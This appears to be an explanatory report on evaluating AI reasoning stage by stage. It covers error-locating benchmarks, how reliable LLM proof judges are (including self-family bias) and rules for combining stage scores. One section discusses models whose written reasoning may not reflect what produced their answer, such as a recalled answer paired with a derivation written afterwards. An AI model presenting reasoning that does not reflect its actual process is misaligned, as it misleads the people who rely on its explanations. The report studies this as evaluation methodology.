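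A model can be much better at recognizing flawless solutions than at locating errors. On the part of ProcessBench that uses GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, recognized 98.5% of the flawless solutions but located the first error in only 45.9% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 62.6%. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for the newer DeepSeek V3.2. When it read each solution once, it located 80.7% of first errors and recognized 79.3% of flawless solutions, for an F1 of 80.0%. With a checking procedure of several stages, it located the same share of errors but raised fewer false alarms, recognizing 95.3% of flawless solutions, which increased its F1 to 87.4%. These are grade-school problems, and models stronger than DeepSeek V3.2 now exist, so the figures don't show the limit of what models can do.

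Errors are harder to find outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same task to 3,595 solutions in nine areas of science and logic, written by 15 models. Three people labelled each solution, and the researchers discarded any that still had no majority label after two rounds of discussion. They tested general language models and *process reward models*, which are trained to score individual steps. Both kinds were markedly worse at finding these errors than at finding errors in mathematics. The general models were more likely to report too many errors, and the process reward models were more likely to miss them.

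ProcessBench and PRISM-Bench both measure how well a model finds errors in solutions it is given. In PRISM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, the model has to find the first wrong step in a worked solution to a visual puzzle. Neither benchmark's scores show whether a model's own solutions are sound or, if they aren't, at which stage they go wrong.

A model can be good at answering questions but poor at checking solutions. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on questions about audio recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered the questions fairly well but scored 42.1 at checking solutions, compared with 37.2 for random guessing. Two Gemma models answered less accurately but checked solutions better, scoring about 50. Several of the strongest checkers were also worse at checking their own solutions than those of other models.

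The human labels, however, do contain information about the models that wrote the solutions, so an evaluator who groups the labels by model can see where each one first goes wrong. This gives the step number of the error but not its stage. If one model sets up a problem in one step and another takes four, an error at step 3 probably comes after the set-up for the first model and during it for the second. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem because some models wrote short fragments and others long paragraphs, so they had Qwen3-32B redraw the step boundaries before anyone labelled the steps. That makes step numbers more comparable, but a stage profile would still require someone to assign each step to a stage.

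### How to mark the steps after an error

Sun and colleagues say they label only the first error because this avoids having to decide whether a later step is wrong if it follows correctly from a false premise. However, the label doesn't show how well the model did on the rest of the solution. A model whose only mistake is at step 2 gets the same label as a model that makes that mistake and three more after it.

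Zhao and colleagues instead marked all 23,497 steps in their 3,872 solutions, using a rule that separates *local validity* from *propagation*. A step after an error still counts as correct if it follows from its immediate context, adds no new mistake, and only restates or organizes what the model has so far. It counts as wrong if it treats the earlier mistake as a fact and uses it to advance the solution, for instance by ruling out an option or choosing the final answer.

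Suppose a model claims to hear a dog bark in a recording that contains no dog, and a later step picks an answer because of the bark. Under this rule, both steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues classify the second as the same type of error as the first, a false claim about what is in the recording. They don't call it a reasoning error, because the inference would have been fine if there had been a dog.

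The choice of rule can change a score completely. For problem B, where the model's only mistake was in the set-up, three ways to mark the work are:

| Rule | Set up | Derive | Calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each stage by what the model wrote before it | fail | pass | pass |
| Stop at the first error | fail | not marked | not marked |
| Count the use of an earlier error as an error | fail | fail | fail |

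The first rule, used in the earlier tank tables, gives an average stage score of 67%. The last rule, from AudioProcessBench, gives the same work a score of zero. A developer deciding what to train would want the first rule, because it shows that the model's algebra and arithmetic are fine. Someone who wants to reuse an intermediate result would prefer the last, because every number after the set-up is wrong.

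Error counts under the AudioProcessBench rule include both original mistakes and their consequences. Zhao and colleagues marked 41.3% of all steps as wrong, and about a third of those were false claims that a sound was present or absent. But a single false claim that a dog barked can lead to several wrong steps of this type, so the figures don't show how often models make a new mistake of each type.

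Another exception comes from the first round of labelling, in which two language models were told to mark a false step as correct unless a later step relied on the false claim or it appeared in the final answer. This is almost the reverse of the test for logical closeness. Step 8 of the logarithm solution is false and unused, so a model following these instructions would mark it correct, yet it is the only step that stops the graph from being closed. An evaluator can ignore such a step when checking whether an error affected the answer, but not when checking whether the whole text is reliable.

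### The visible error may not be the first

An error can become visible long after it enters a solution. The answer given for problem B was 10 minutes. At the true net rate of 8 litres a minute, the tank would hold 40 + 8 × 10 = 120 litres after 10 minutes instead of 200, so checking the last line shows that the answer is wrong. But the calculation in that line is correct, and the mistake is in the set-up.

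Automatic checkers can misplace the error in the same way. Many read a solution from the beginning and report the first step that doesn't seem to follow from earlier steps. Wang and colleagues argue that a false step may look plausible when the checker reaches it and suspicious only after its consequences appear.

In one medical example, a ten-year-old boy has recently developed diabetes and needs daily insulin, and the model must identify what is damaging the insulin-producing cells in his pancreas. The case points to type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system attacks these cells. At step 2, the model commits to a claim about the cause without enough support. Steps 3 and 4 accurately describe the genes and immune cells involved in the disease. Step 5 refers to furosemide-producing cells instead of insulin-producing cells (furosemide is a drug that increases urination). A checker that worked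 only forwards marked step 5 as the error, where the mistake is obvious, but the correct label is step 2.

Wang and colleagues' own method, *Progression-aware Reasoning Origin* (PRO), identified step 2 as the likely source of the error. PRO has a language model check whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it can support the next step. If a step follows but can't support the next one, PRO breaks both into smaller pieces and checks them again to find where the failure becomes visible. The model then lists up to five possible sources from anywhere in the solution and rewrites each one. PRO tests whether each rewrite removes the inconsistency, and the model uses the results to choose the most likely source.

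A forward checker flags any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. PRO starts with all of those flags and adds more by asking about the next step, so before it rechecks the pieces, its first flag can't come later than the forward checker's. An earlier flag isn't always the right one, so PRO then compares the suspect steps.

Tracing errors back helps most when solutions are long. Wang and colleagues compared PRO with the forward checker on an arithmetic task of adjustable size, using Llama 3.3 70B for both. At the smallest size, the forward checker had an F1 of 99.4% and PRO had 98.4%. At the largest, the forward checker fell to 46.6% and PRO to 56.5%. On the short GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, the two methods scored almost the same. With Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, their F1 scores work out to 79.3% for the forward checker and 79.1% for PRO.

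PRO made more difference on medical solutions, but it recognized fewer of the flawless ones. With DeepSeek V3.2, it located 42.2% of first errors, compared with 33.8% for the forward checker, but recognized 48.9% of flawless solutions, compared with 59.1%. With Llama 3.3 70B, it located 27.1% of errors instead of 12.4%, and its score on flawless solutions fell by less than two percentage points. PRO still missed the source of more than half the errors with every model tested.

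These medical errors were also artificial. The test set has 225 unchanged solutions and 225 copies with an inserted error, and the correct label is the place of insertion. Mistakes that models make on their own may be easier or harder to trace. Still, the experiment shows that a forward checker can mark an error later than it occurred, especially in long solutions. If evaluators use such a checker to build a stage profile, some failures they assign to later stages may have started earlier.

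## How far can a verdict on a single step be trusted?

Scoring every step of a solution takes many verdicts, instead of the one needed to score its final answer. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people judged 1,860 steps across 200 solutions to hard mathematics problems. Any of those verdicts can be wrong, and a grader accurate enough for final answers may not be accurate enough for long chains of steps.

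### How small grading errors add up

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent. It then has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of accepting every step of a flawless 20-step solution, so it rejects about a third of such solutions. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, it accepts only about 36% of them.

| Sound steps wrongly rejected | Flawless 5-step solutions passed | Flawless 10-step solutions passed | Flawless 20-step solutions passed |
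|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

To pass 95% of flawless 20-step solutions, a judge could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 390.

False rejections lower the average over steps less than the joint score. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, flawless 20-step solutions still average 98%, though their joint score is 67%. But the average depends on the marking rule. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instructs its judge to mark a step wrong if it rests on an earlier error. If each step builds on the one before and the judge applies this rule consistently, one false rejection causes every later step to be marked wrong too, and the average drops to 81%.

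False alarms also distort the reported position of the first error. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps will report a first error in the first ten steps of 40% of flawless 20-step solutions, and in the last ten steps of 24%. The second figure is lower because the judge can report a late first error only if it has accepted every earlier step. An inaccurate judge can therefore make models seem to fail early.

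A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, it may misunderstand an unusual method and reject many steps in one solution but none in others. More than 67% of flawless solutions would then pass. Judges also miss errors, which raises scores.

### Tests, exact values and experts

Running code gives the most repeatable verdicts. A test gives the same result every time, however persuasive the model's explanation of its program is. But the test can be wrong, as some of SciCode's were, and it only checks the behaviour its writer thought of.

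EngTrace's checking program, which compares a model's intermediate values with exact ones, was usually right when it flagged a calculation, but it missed many flawed steps, and many steps contain no number to compare. Lean can check every step of a proof, including those without numbers, but the model's ordinary prose has to be translated into Lean first. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) calls automatic translation brittle and grades the prose directly instead.

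Language models are very good at marking final answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' final answers with the correct ones. It can recognize that "all real numbers except −4" is the same answer as a pair of intervals. On 800 answers, it disagreed with human graders 9 times. It rejected 8 of the 525 right answers, or 1.5%, which hardly matters when each solution needs one verdict. But a judge that rejected correct steps at the same rate would pass only 74% of flawless 20-step solutions, and judging a step in a proof is harder than comparing two answers.

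For proofs, researchers usually treat experts' grades as the truth, but experts disagree too. Ma and colleagues had 41% of their 435 solutions graded by more than one expert, on the 0-to-7 scale of mathematical olympiads. The experts' grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 85% for two experts, who gave the same grade 58% of the time.

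### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reads a proof with a reference solution and grading guidelines, then awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. They tested it on 840 solutions by 14 models to the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench. Its average score for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

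These figures describe averages over 30 problems, so they are weak evidence of how accurate individual verdicts are. If the grader's error on each solution were random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in a 30-problem average would have a standard deviation of only 0.37. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant bias. A grader whose average for every model was one point above the experts' would still have a correlation of 1 with them, and Luong and colleagues say that ProofAutoGrader does tend to score too high.

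LLM judges did much worse on single solutions. Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 graded solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, without giving them a reference solution or guidelines. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

ProofAutoGrader can accept a false step, as it did in a model's attempt to prove an inequality about four positive numbers. Twice the sum of the numbers was at least as large as both their product and eight times the fourth root of their product. From this, the model concluded that eight times the fourth root was at least as large as the product. This doesn't follow, just as 10 being larger than both 7 and 3 doesn't make 3 larger than 7. The human grader gave the solution 0 out of 7, but ProofAutoGrader accepted the step as a correct substitution.

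*ProofGrader*, by Ma and colleagues, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median of five grades. That median was within one point of the expert grade on 77.7% of solutions, compared with 49.5% for a single run of o3 with neither document. The experts could consult an AI-generated assessment before grading, which may have slightly inflated the agreement.

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of solutions too high by more than a point and 12.2% too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so its average grade was almost exactly right. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the solutions on which it had gone badly wrong and found several recurring mistakes:

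- It gave too much credit to proofs that looked complete. In one, DeepSeek-R1 stated that a certain expression is never negative, although simple counterexamples exist and the whole argument depends on it. ProofGrader tended to treat such a fatal error as a missing justification.
- It punished abandoned attempts. On another problem, R1 wrote some wrong equations, started again and produced a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the early errors heavily.
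- It let one slip spread. When o3 mislabelled a point in an otherwise valid geometry solution, ProofGrader treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unproven.

The last two mistakes are especially troublesome for stage scores because the second places the first error in work the model has already discarded, and the third counts one small error as failures at several later stages.

Ospanov and colleagues tested newer judges. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors worth a known number of points, which gave them 48 solutions. They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

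κ = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

Each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size, so a 4-point difference counts 16 times as much as a 1-point difference. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. With a reference solution and marking scheme, the models stayed below 0.70, the level some education researchers accept for automated scoring. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53. Judges also differed in strictness. With the same instructions and 16 votes each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.62 points too low on average, and Kimi K2.5 graded 2.15 points too high. The set is small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, but these results give little reason to think that newer judges were as reliable as experts.

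A judge can have a nearly correct pass rate and still make many mistakes. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 university mathematics proofs by five models. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of seven LLM judges. But it failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed, and passed 39.6% of those they failed. It therefore wrongly failed about 8% of all proofs and wrongly passed about 13%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge least likely to pass flawed proofs, passed 38.0% of them.

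All of these experiments graded whole proofs. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared graders part by part on 30 students' answers to a university proof question with five dependent parts. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and o3-mini each graded every answer. They agreed on the quality of the solution this often:

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and o3-mini |
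|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% |
| E | 93% | 33% |

The model often found real mistakes but graded them more harshly than the assistants did, and it marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. If an evaluator used a judge like this to make a stage profile, the last stage could look weak because the judge graded it most harshly. The sample is small and o3-mini is an old model, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current judges. Still, a reliable profile requires checking the judge at every stage, since good agreement at the first stage doesn't guarantee it at the last.

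### Valid solutions that take another route

A model could solve the tank problem without writing an equation, by reasoning that the tank needs 160 more litres and gains 8 litres a minute, so it takes 20 minutes to fill. A program that looks for 40 + (12 − 4)t = 200 would fail this correct solution at the set-up stage. In their survey of step-checking methods, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn that matching steps to a reference may work for simple arithmetic but not for more complex mathematics.

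LLM judges can make the same mistake. ProofAutoGrader gave 0 out of 7 to a geometry solution that the human grader gave 6. The solution used a different method from the reference. Its main lemma was false as stated because it left out a condition, but adding the condition made the proof easy, and the rest of the solution was complete.

The usual remedy is to tell the judge to accept other methods. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, instructs the judge to match each step of a valid alternative solution to the part of the marking scheme that serves the same logical purpose. In the tank example, "gains 8 litres a minute" would earn the credit for setting up the equation.

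This flexibility helps only if the judge is good enough to use it. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 flexible instructions, its average error was 0.96 points, compared with 1.10 when they told it to follow the marking scheme strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error instead rose from 1.23 under strict instructions to 1.34 under flexible ones. Gemini was already too generous, and the flexible instructions made it more so.

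Another remedy is to collect more reference solutions. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gathered many solutions to each olympiad problem from an online forum. Their system groups similar solutions, finds the group closest to the proof being graded, and writes a marking scheme from that group. They report that this agreed with human grades better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a grade directly. On their MathArena solutions, the direct method came within one point of the human grade 32% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have done so 56% of the time. But new problems have no forum solutions to gather, and an original proof may not resemble any group.

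Even expert graders may fail to credit some valid but unusual proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues told their graders to give full marks to any complete proof, whatever its method, but acknowledge that their data may still undercount such proofs.

### Judges that favour their own model family

Using one company's model to grade several companies' models may give that company an advantage. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average and o3's proofs 0.09 points too low. Experts rated o3's proofs higher than Gemini's, but by less than the 1.5-point difference between those errors, so Gemini's grades would have put its own proofs ahead of o3's.

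Not every judge favors proofs from its own model family. In a single run, o3 scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low. DeepSeek-R1 scored its own proofs 0.99 points too high, but was almost equally generous to Gemini's. After Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, the effect of the judge and prover belonging to the same family was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is negligible. The evidence supports checking a judge for family bias rather than assuming it.

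Using judges from several families should dilute a preference that only one of them has. Asking the same judge repeatedly can't do this, because a consistent preference shows up in every run. Repetition mainly removes random variation, and the gain is small. Five runs reduced ProofGrader's average error from 0.98 points to 0.93.

Judges from different families may also share a weakness. Suppose three judges each pass 38% of flawed proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did. Even if their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would still pass 32%. Requiring all three to approve would cut that to about 5%, but if each judge also wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, the panel would reject 14% of them. If all three accept the same polished but false argument, neither rule helps much.

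A human audit can measure these errors and correct for them. Let h be the share of sound proofs that the judge fails, m the share of flawed proofs that it passes, and q its overall pass rate. The true share of sound proofs, T, then satisfies q = T(1 − h) + (1 − T)m, which gives

T = (q − m)/(1 − h − m).

For DeepSeek-V3, this is (0.722 − 0.396)/(1 − 0.123 − 0.396), or about 68%, which matches the experts' pass rate.

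The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which proofs are sound, so it can't fix a label for the first error in a particular solution. It also requires h and m to be the same in the audited sample as in the rest of the work. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges were often too lenient in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, so an audit in one field may give the wrong correction in another. If a judge is biased toward one model family, each family needs its own audit, and a stage profile needs one for each stage. These audits take a lot of expert time. The experts in Gonzalez and colleagues' study spent more than 1,000 hours on the proofs, about 45 minutes each.

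### Written reasoning and the real cause of an answer

Even a perfect judge of the written steps would assess only the text, not whether the steps produced the answer. A model that had seen the tank problem during training might recall the answer, 20, and write a correct derivation to go with it. Every stage would pass, even though the derivation played no part in producing the answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* distinguishes checking whether an explanation is correct from checking whether it shows what determined the answer.

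Lee and Hockenmaier point out that researchers often use "faithfulness" for two different properties. Some mean that the reasoning is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps, and others mean that it accurately represents the model's internal process. A judge who reads the solution can assess only its consistency.

A correct answer that follows an invalid step suggests that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a ProcessBench result in which 51.8% of correct answers to one set of olympiad-level problems came with invalid reasoning. They describe cases in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question while writing an invalid argument. But the percentage doesn't show how often models guess this way, because many errors are side remarks or small slips that don't affect the answer.

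Finding the cause requires an experiment. An evaluator could change the net rate in the model's reasoning from 8 litres a minute to 16 and let the model continue from there. If the model now answers 10 minutes, the altered line influenced the answer. If it still answers 20, it may have ignored the line or silently corrected the mistake. The result also applies to the edited text, not the one the model wrote. Evaluators can't run the experiment if the provider hides the reasoning or shows only a summary.

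A simpler test is to change the numbers in the problem and run the model again. A model that only remembers "20" will fail when the leak drains 7 litres a minute. This tests whether the model can solve this kind of problem, which is often what the evaluator wants to know, but it doesn't show how the model solves it. That doesn't matter to someone who just needs a correct proof or a working program, but it matters much more to a developer who wants to train away a weakness at one stage, because the model may have gone wrong at a different stage from the one where the error appears in the text.

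## How can stage results be combined into one score?

A leaderboard ranks models by one number, so an evaluator who has scored every stage must still choose how to combine the scores. Some of the six common rules start from the stage averages, while others use the results of each attempt separately. Only the per-attempt results show whether a model succeeds at the stages in the same attempt.

### Six rules and three models

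For n stages with pass rates p₁ to pₙ, the rules are:

- The *arithmetic mean*, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, is the average stage score. A strong stage makes up for a weak one.
- The *geometric mean*, (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), equals the arithmetic mean when all stages score the same and falls below it when they differ. It is zero if any stage scores zero.
- The *minimum* is the lowest pass rate.
- The *joint score* is the share of items on which every stage passes in the same attempt.
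- *Stages passed in a row* is the number of stages a model passes before its first failure on an item, averaged over the items.
- A *first-error penalty* starts from an average and subtracts points according to where the first error occurs, usually more for an earlier one.

In the earlier example, model A failed all three stages on the same 10 problems out of 100, B failed a different 10 at each stage, and C set up 30 problems wrongly but made no other mistakes. The first five rules give:

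| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Joint score | Passed in a row, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.7 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 2.4 |
| C | 90% | 88.8% | 70% | 70% | 2.1 |

The geometric mean lowers C's score by barely a point, although C gets the equation wrong in three problems out of ten. The minimum shows the weak stage much more clearly. The joint score separates A from B, but the other two rules can't, because they start from the stage averages, which are the same for A and B.

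The average number of stages passed in a row gives all three models different scores. It is the sum of the share of problems on which a model passes the first stage, the share on which it passes the first two, and the share on which it passes all three. For B this is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. However, the score mixes how often a model fails with how late it fails, so models with different accuracy can get the same score. A model that failed only the last stage, on 30 problems, would get 1 + 1 + 0.7 = 2.7, the same as A, even though A solves 90 problems and this model solves 70.

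The order of the calculation also matters. A problem with one failed stage has marks such as 1, 1 and 0, whose minimum and geometric mean are both 0. If an evaluator applies either rule within each problem and then averages over the problems, the result is exactly the joint score. If the evaluator averages over the problems first, the evaluator loses the information about which failures occurred in the same problem, and no formula can recover it from the stage averages.

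### One early slip in a long conversation

Joint scores are older than today's language models. A program that books hotels by conversation keeps a record of everything the user has asked for so far, such as the hotel's name, the number of guests and the number of nights. *Joint goal accuracy* is the share of conversation turns at which the whole record is correct. Researchers have used it since a 2014 competition in tracking such records.

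*Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (Dey, Kummara and Desarkar, 2022) works through a conversation of six turns. In the third turn, the program fails to record that the hotel is central and has zero stars. It handles two of the later turns correctly, but the hotel's location and star rating are still missing from the record, so all of the last four turns count as wrong. Joint goal accuracy, the share of turns counted as correct, is 2/6, or 33%. *Slot accuracy*, which marks each of the 30 possible entries separately, is 94%.

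Critics of joint goal accuracy have long objected that one early mistake makes every later turn count as wrong. If the program's only mistake had come in the last turn, it would have scored 83%. This penalty for early mistakes is common. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) examined 999 test conversations and found that 642 ended with a wrong record. In those conversations, the first wrong record mostly came near the beginning, so the score showed very little about how the program handled the later turns.

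This objection applies less to the joint score used here. Joint goal accuracy marks every turn, so it penalizes an uncorrected mistake repeatedly. The joint score marks each item once, so a mistake has the same effect at any stage. Because wrong records are seldom corrected, joint goal accuracy is more like a count of stages passed in a row.

Slot accuracy, by contrast, is too lenient. Dey and colleagues point out that a program that records nothing still scores about 81%, because most conversations use only a few of the 30 entries. Among the ten programs that Kim and colleagues compared, slot accuracy varied by only 1.1 percentage points, while joint goal accuracy varied by 14.3.

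Dey and colleagues propose a compromise. If the program handles a turn correctly but the record is still wrong because of a mistake x turns earlier, the turn earns

1 − e^(−λx),

where λ sets how quickly the score forgives. With λ = 0.5, the turn after a mistake earns 0.39 and the next one 0.63, and the six-turn conversation scores about 46%. Setting λ to zero gives back joint goal accuracy. Eleven people then rated whether the program had kept track of 100 conversations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with the new score and 0.33 with the old one, which is a small gain. A turn with a new mistake still earns nothing, however much else in it is right, as *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024) notes. And the hotel's missing entries are no less missing three turns later, so whether forgiveness makes sense depends on whether the score is meant to describe the program's skill or the booking.

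### Joint scores for answers and evidence

Fact-checking researchers used a joint score to stop systems from getting credit for a lucky verdict. *FEVER* (2018) is a collection of claims that annotators labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or impossible to settle from it. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justify the verdict. A system's answer to a claim counts towards the FEVER score only if its label is right and its evidence, limited to five sentences, includes a complete set of the marked sentences. *AmbiFC* (2021) argues that systems can game this rule because it doesn't penalize unnecessary sentences. For each claim, *AmbiFC* instead multiplies a score for the evidence by 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

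HotpotQA, a 2018 collection of questions that require facts from more than one article, has a joint measure that allows partial credit. A system returns an answer and the sentences that support it. *Precision* is the share of what it returned that belongs there, and *recall* is the share of what belongs there that it returned. The joint measure multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, then takes the harmonic mean of the results:

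P = P(answer) × P(support), R = R(answer) × R(support), joint F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose the correct answer is "Bernard Shaw" and the system answers "Shaw", for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. It also returns both correct supporting sentences and two irrelevant ones, for a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The answer and the support each have an F1 of 0.67. Multiplying the two precisions and the two recalls gives 0.5 in each case, so the joint F1 is 0.5. The product of the two F1 scores is slightly lower, at 0.44, and *XHotpotQA* (2026) warns against confusing it with the joint F1. Because the multiplication is done within each question, the joint measure still reflects whether good answers and good evidence occur together. Later work, such as *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023), extends the measure to three parts.

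*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict version. It has 300 questions that an agent must answer by searching and calculating from two years of synthetic records for 761 devices in a power system, including hourly measurements, inspection reports and fault reports. Each answer has several fields. *Joint accuracy* counts a question as correct only if every field is right, and *field accuracy* is the average share of fields that are right.

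GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint accuracy of nine models, at 74.2% averaged over three kinds of question. On questions about a single device, joint accuracy is often close to the share of fields a model gets right. When GLM-5.3 had to reapply fault rules to past events, for example, its joint accuracy was 96.7% and it got 97.4% of the fields right. On questions that compare several devices, GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.0% of the fields right but answered only 48.7% of the questions with every field correct.

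The benchmark also records how much of the required evidence each agent found and read. Kimi K3 read 67.9% of it on the comparison questions, the second-highest share, but answered only 2.7% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models have the evidence they need and fail at calculating and comparing. But 67.9% is an average, so the agent may have missed evidence about at least one device on nearly every question, and one missing device can spoil a comparison. Counting only the questions for which the agent had read all the evidence would show how often the reasoning alone was at fault.

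### Geometric means in DISCERN

DISCERN, the benchmark of life-science research, uses a geometric mean because Huang and colleagues did not want strength at one level of research to fully make up for weakness at another. They tested eight models on 203 tasks across three levels, and they set and scored each level separately.

At the first level, the agent receives a real dataset and must decide whether it is fit to use. Some datasets contain a planted defect, such as contamination, and others are sound. At the second level, the agent carries out an analysis that may contain a trap. In one task, the software's default setting suits narrow regions of DNA, but the chemical mark being studied covers broad ones, so the program runs without an error but underestimates the marked area. At the third level, the agent reads a set of results, some of which contradict its stated expectations, and may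 propose a hypothesis and a way to test it. Three other models criticize the proposal, and an LLM judge then scores its use of evidence, reasoning and novelty. The researchers review these scores.

The tasks belong to eight tracks, such as protein stability or gene-editing screens. The score for a track is

(L1 × L2 × L3)^(1/3),

where L1, L2 and L3 are the model's average scores at the three levels, and the overall score is the ordinary mean of the eight tracks. The rule matters most when one level collapses. GLM-5.3 scored only 3.5 out of 100 for analysis in the gene-editing track. If it had matched its overall averages of 83.5 and 71.1 at the other two levels there, the arithmetic mean would be about 53 and the geometric mean about 27.

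GPT-6 Astra came first with 78.1. Huang and colleagues warn that their scores are not probabilities of end-to-end success, so this doesn't mean Astra would complete about 78% of research projects from raw data to hypothesis. DISCERN has no end-to-end runs, and its level scores include partial credit, so they aren't pass rates. Even if they were pass rates, and failures at the three levels were independent, the chance of passing all three would be the product of the scores, not their geometric mean. For Astra's averages of 86.1, 76.8 and 72.8, the product is about 48%.

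Perfect scores were much rarer than these averages suggest. Across all models, agents earned full marks in 60.8% of evaluations at the first level, 34.2% at the second and 0.6% at the third, or a single perfect score in roughly 170 evaluations. Each level has its own marking scheme, and a hypothesis gets full marks only if the judge finds nothing to improve in its evidence, reasoning or novelty. So the drop from 60.8% to 0.6% doesn't measure how much harder each level is. Multiplying the three rates would give about 0.1%, but that isn't an end-to-end success rate.

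A combined score also reflects any oddities in the stage scores. At the third level, an agent can earn partial credit for declining to propose a hypothesis if it gives a good reason. Astra had the highest average at that level, 72.8, but submitted only one hypothesis in 20 eligible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 4 in 22, while Claude Opus 5 submitted 17 in 21, and their submitted hypotheses were almost equally novel. Sol's higher score at this level, 70.0 against 63.0, is therefore a weak reason to choose it over Opus for forming new hypotheses. No rule for combining the levels could correct this, because the problem is in what the third score counts.

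### Counting stages until the first failure

*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) scores a model by the number of stages it passes before its first failure, which ends the run. The model controls a simulated robot in a hospital through a chore with five stages, such as counting surgical instruments. Nobody resets the scene between stages, so if the robot parks a trolley slightly off its mark, the trolley is still off its mark when the robot has to pick something up from it.

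The first results cover 15 runs by three models on three of ten planned chores. All 15 runs passed the first sub-task, 8 passed the second, 4 the third, 2 the fourth and 2 the fifth. Adding these counts and dividing by 15 gives an average of about 2.1 sub-tasks passed in a row per run. The prompt spells out the moves needed for the first sub-task, so a score of 1 means that the model passed nothing without guidance.

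Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.6, GPT-6.1 Sol 2.2 and GPT-6.1 Terra 2.4. Jena and colleagues decline to rank the models on this evidence because each attempted each situation only once. They also used Opus while choosing the versions of the chores, so its results can't be fairly compared with those of the other models.

Stopping at the first failure leaves the later stages unmeasured. In one chore, all three models failed the second sub-task, pushing a drip stand to a mark beside a bed. Each scored 1, and the runs don't show whether any of them could have done the remaining three sub-tasks. Jena and colleagues plan to restart failed runs from a correct scene, but have not yet done so.

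### Extra penalties for early errors

A first-error penalty keeps the marks for later steps and subtracts points for an early mistake. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, do this in ReasoningMath-Plus, a set of 150 mathematics problems. For each problem, people wrote a *reasoning skeleton*, a list of 2 to 10 assertions that a correct solution needs. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each step of a model's solution with the skeleton and marks it valid or invalid. A formula called HCRS (Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score) then turns the marks into a score from 0 to 10:

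score = max(0, base − length penalty − early-error penalty).

The base is 10 times the share of valid steps. The length penalty depends on how far the number of steps, N, is from the length of the skeleton, L. With r = |N − L|/L, it is

4 × r × e^r,

or 1.5 times as much if the solution is shorter than the skeleton, up to a maximum of 3 points. The early-error penalty for a first error at step t is

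5 × (1 − H(t − 1)/H_max).

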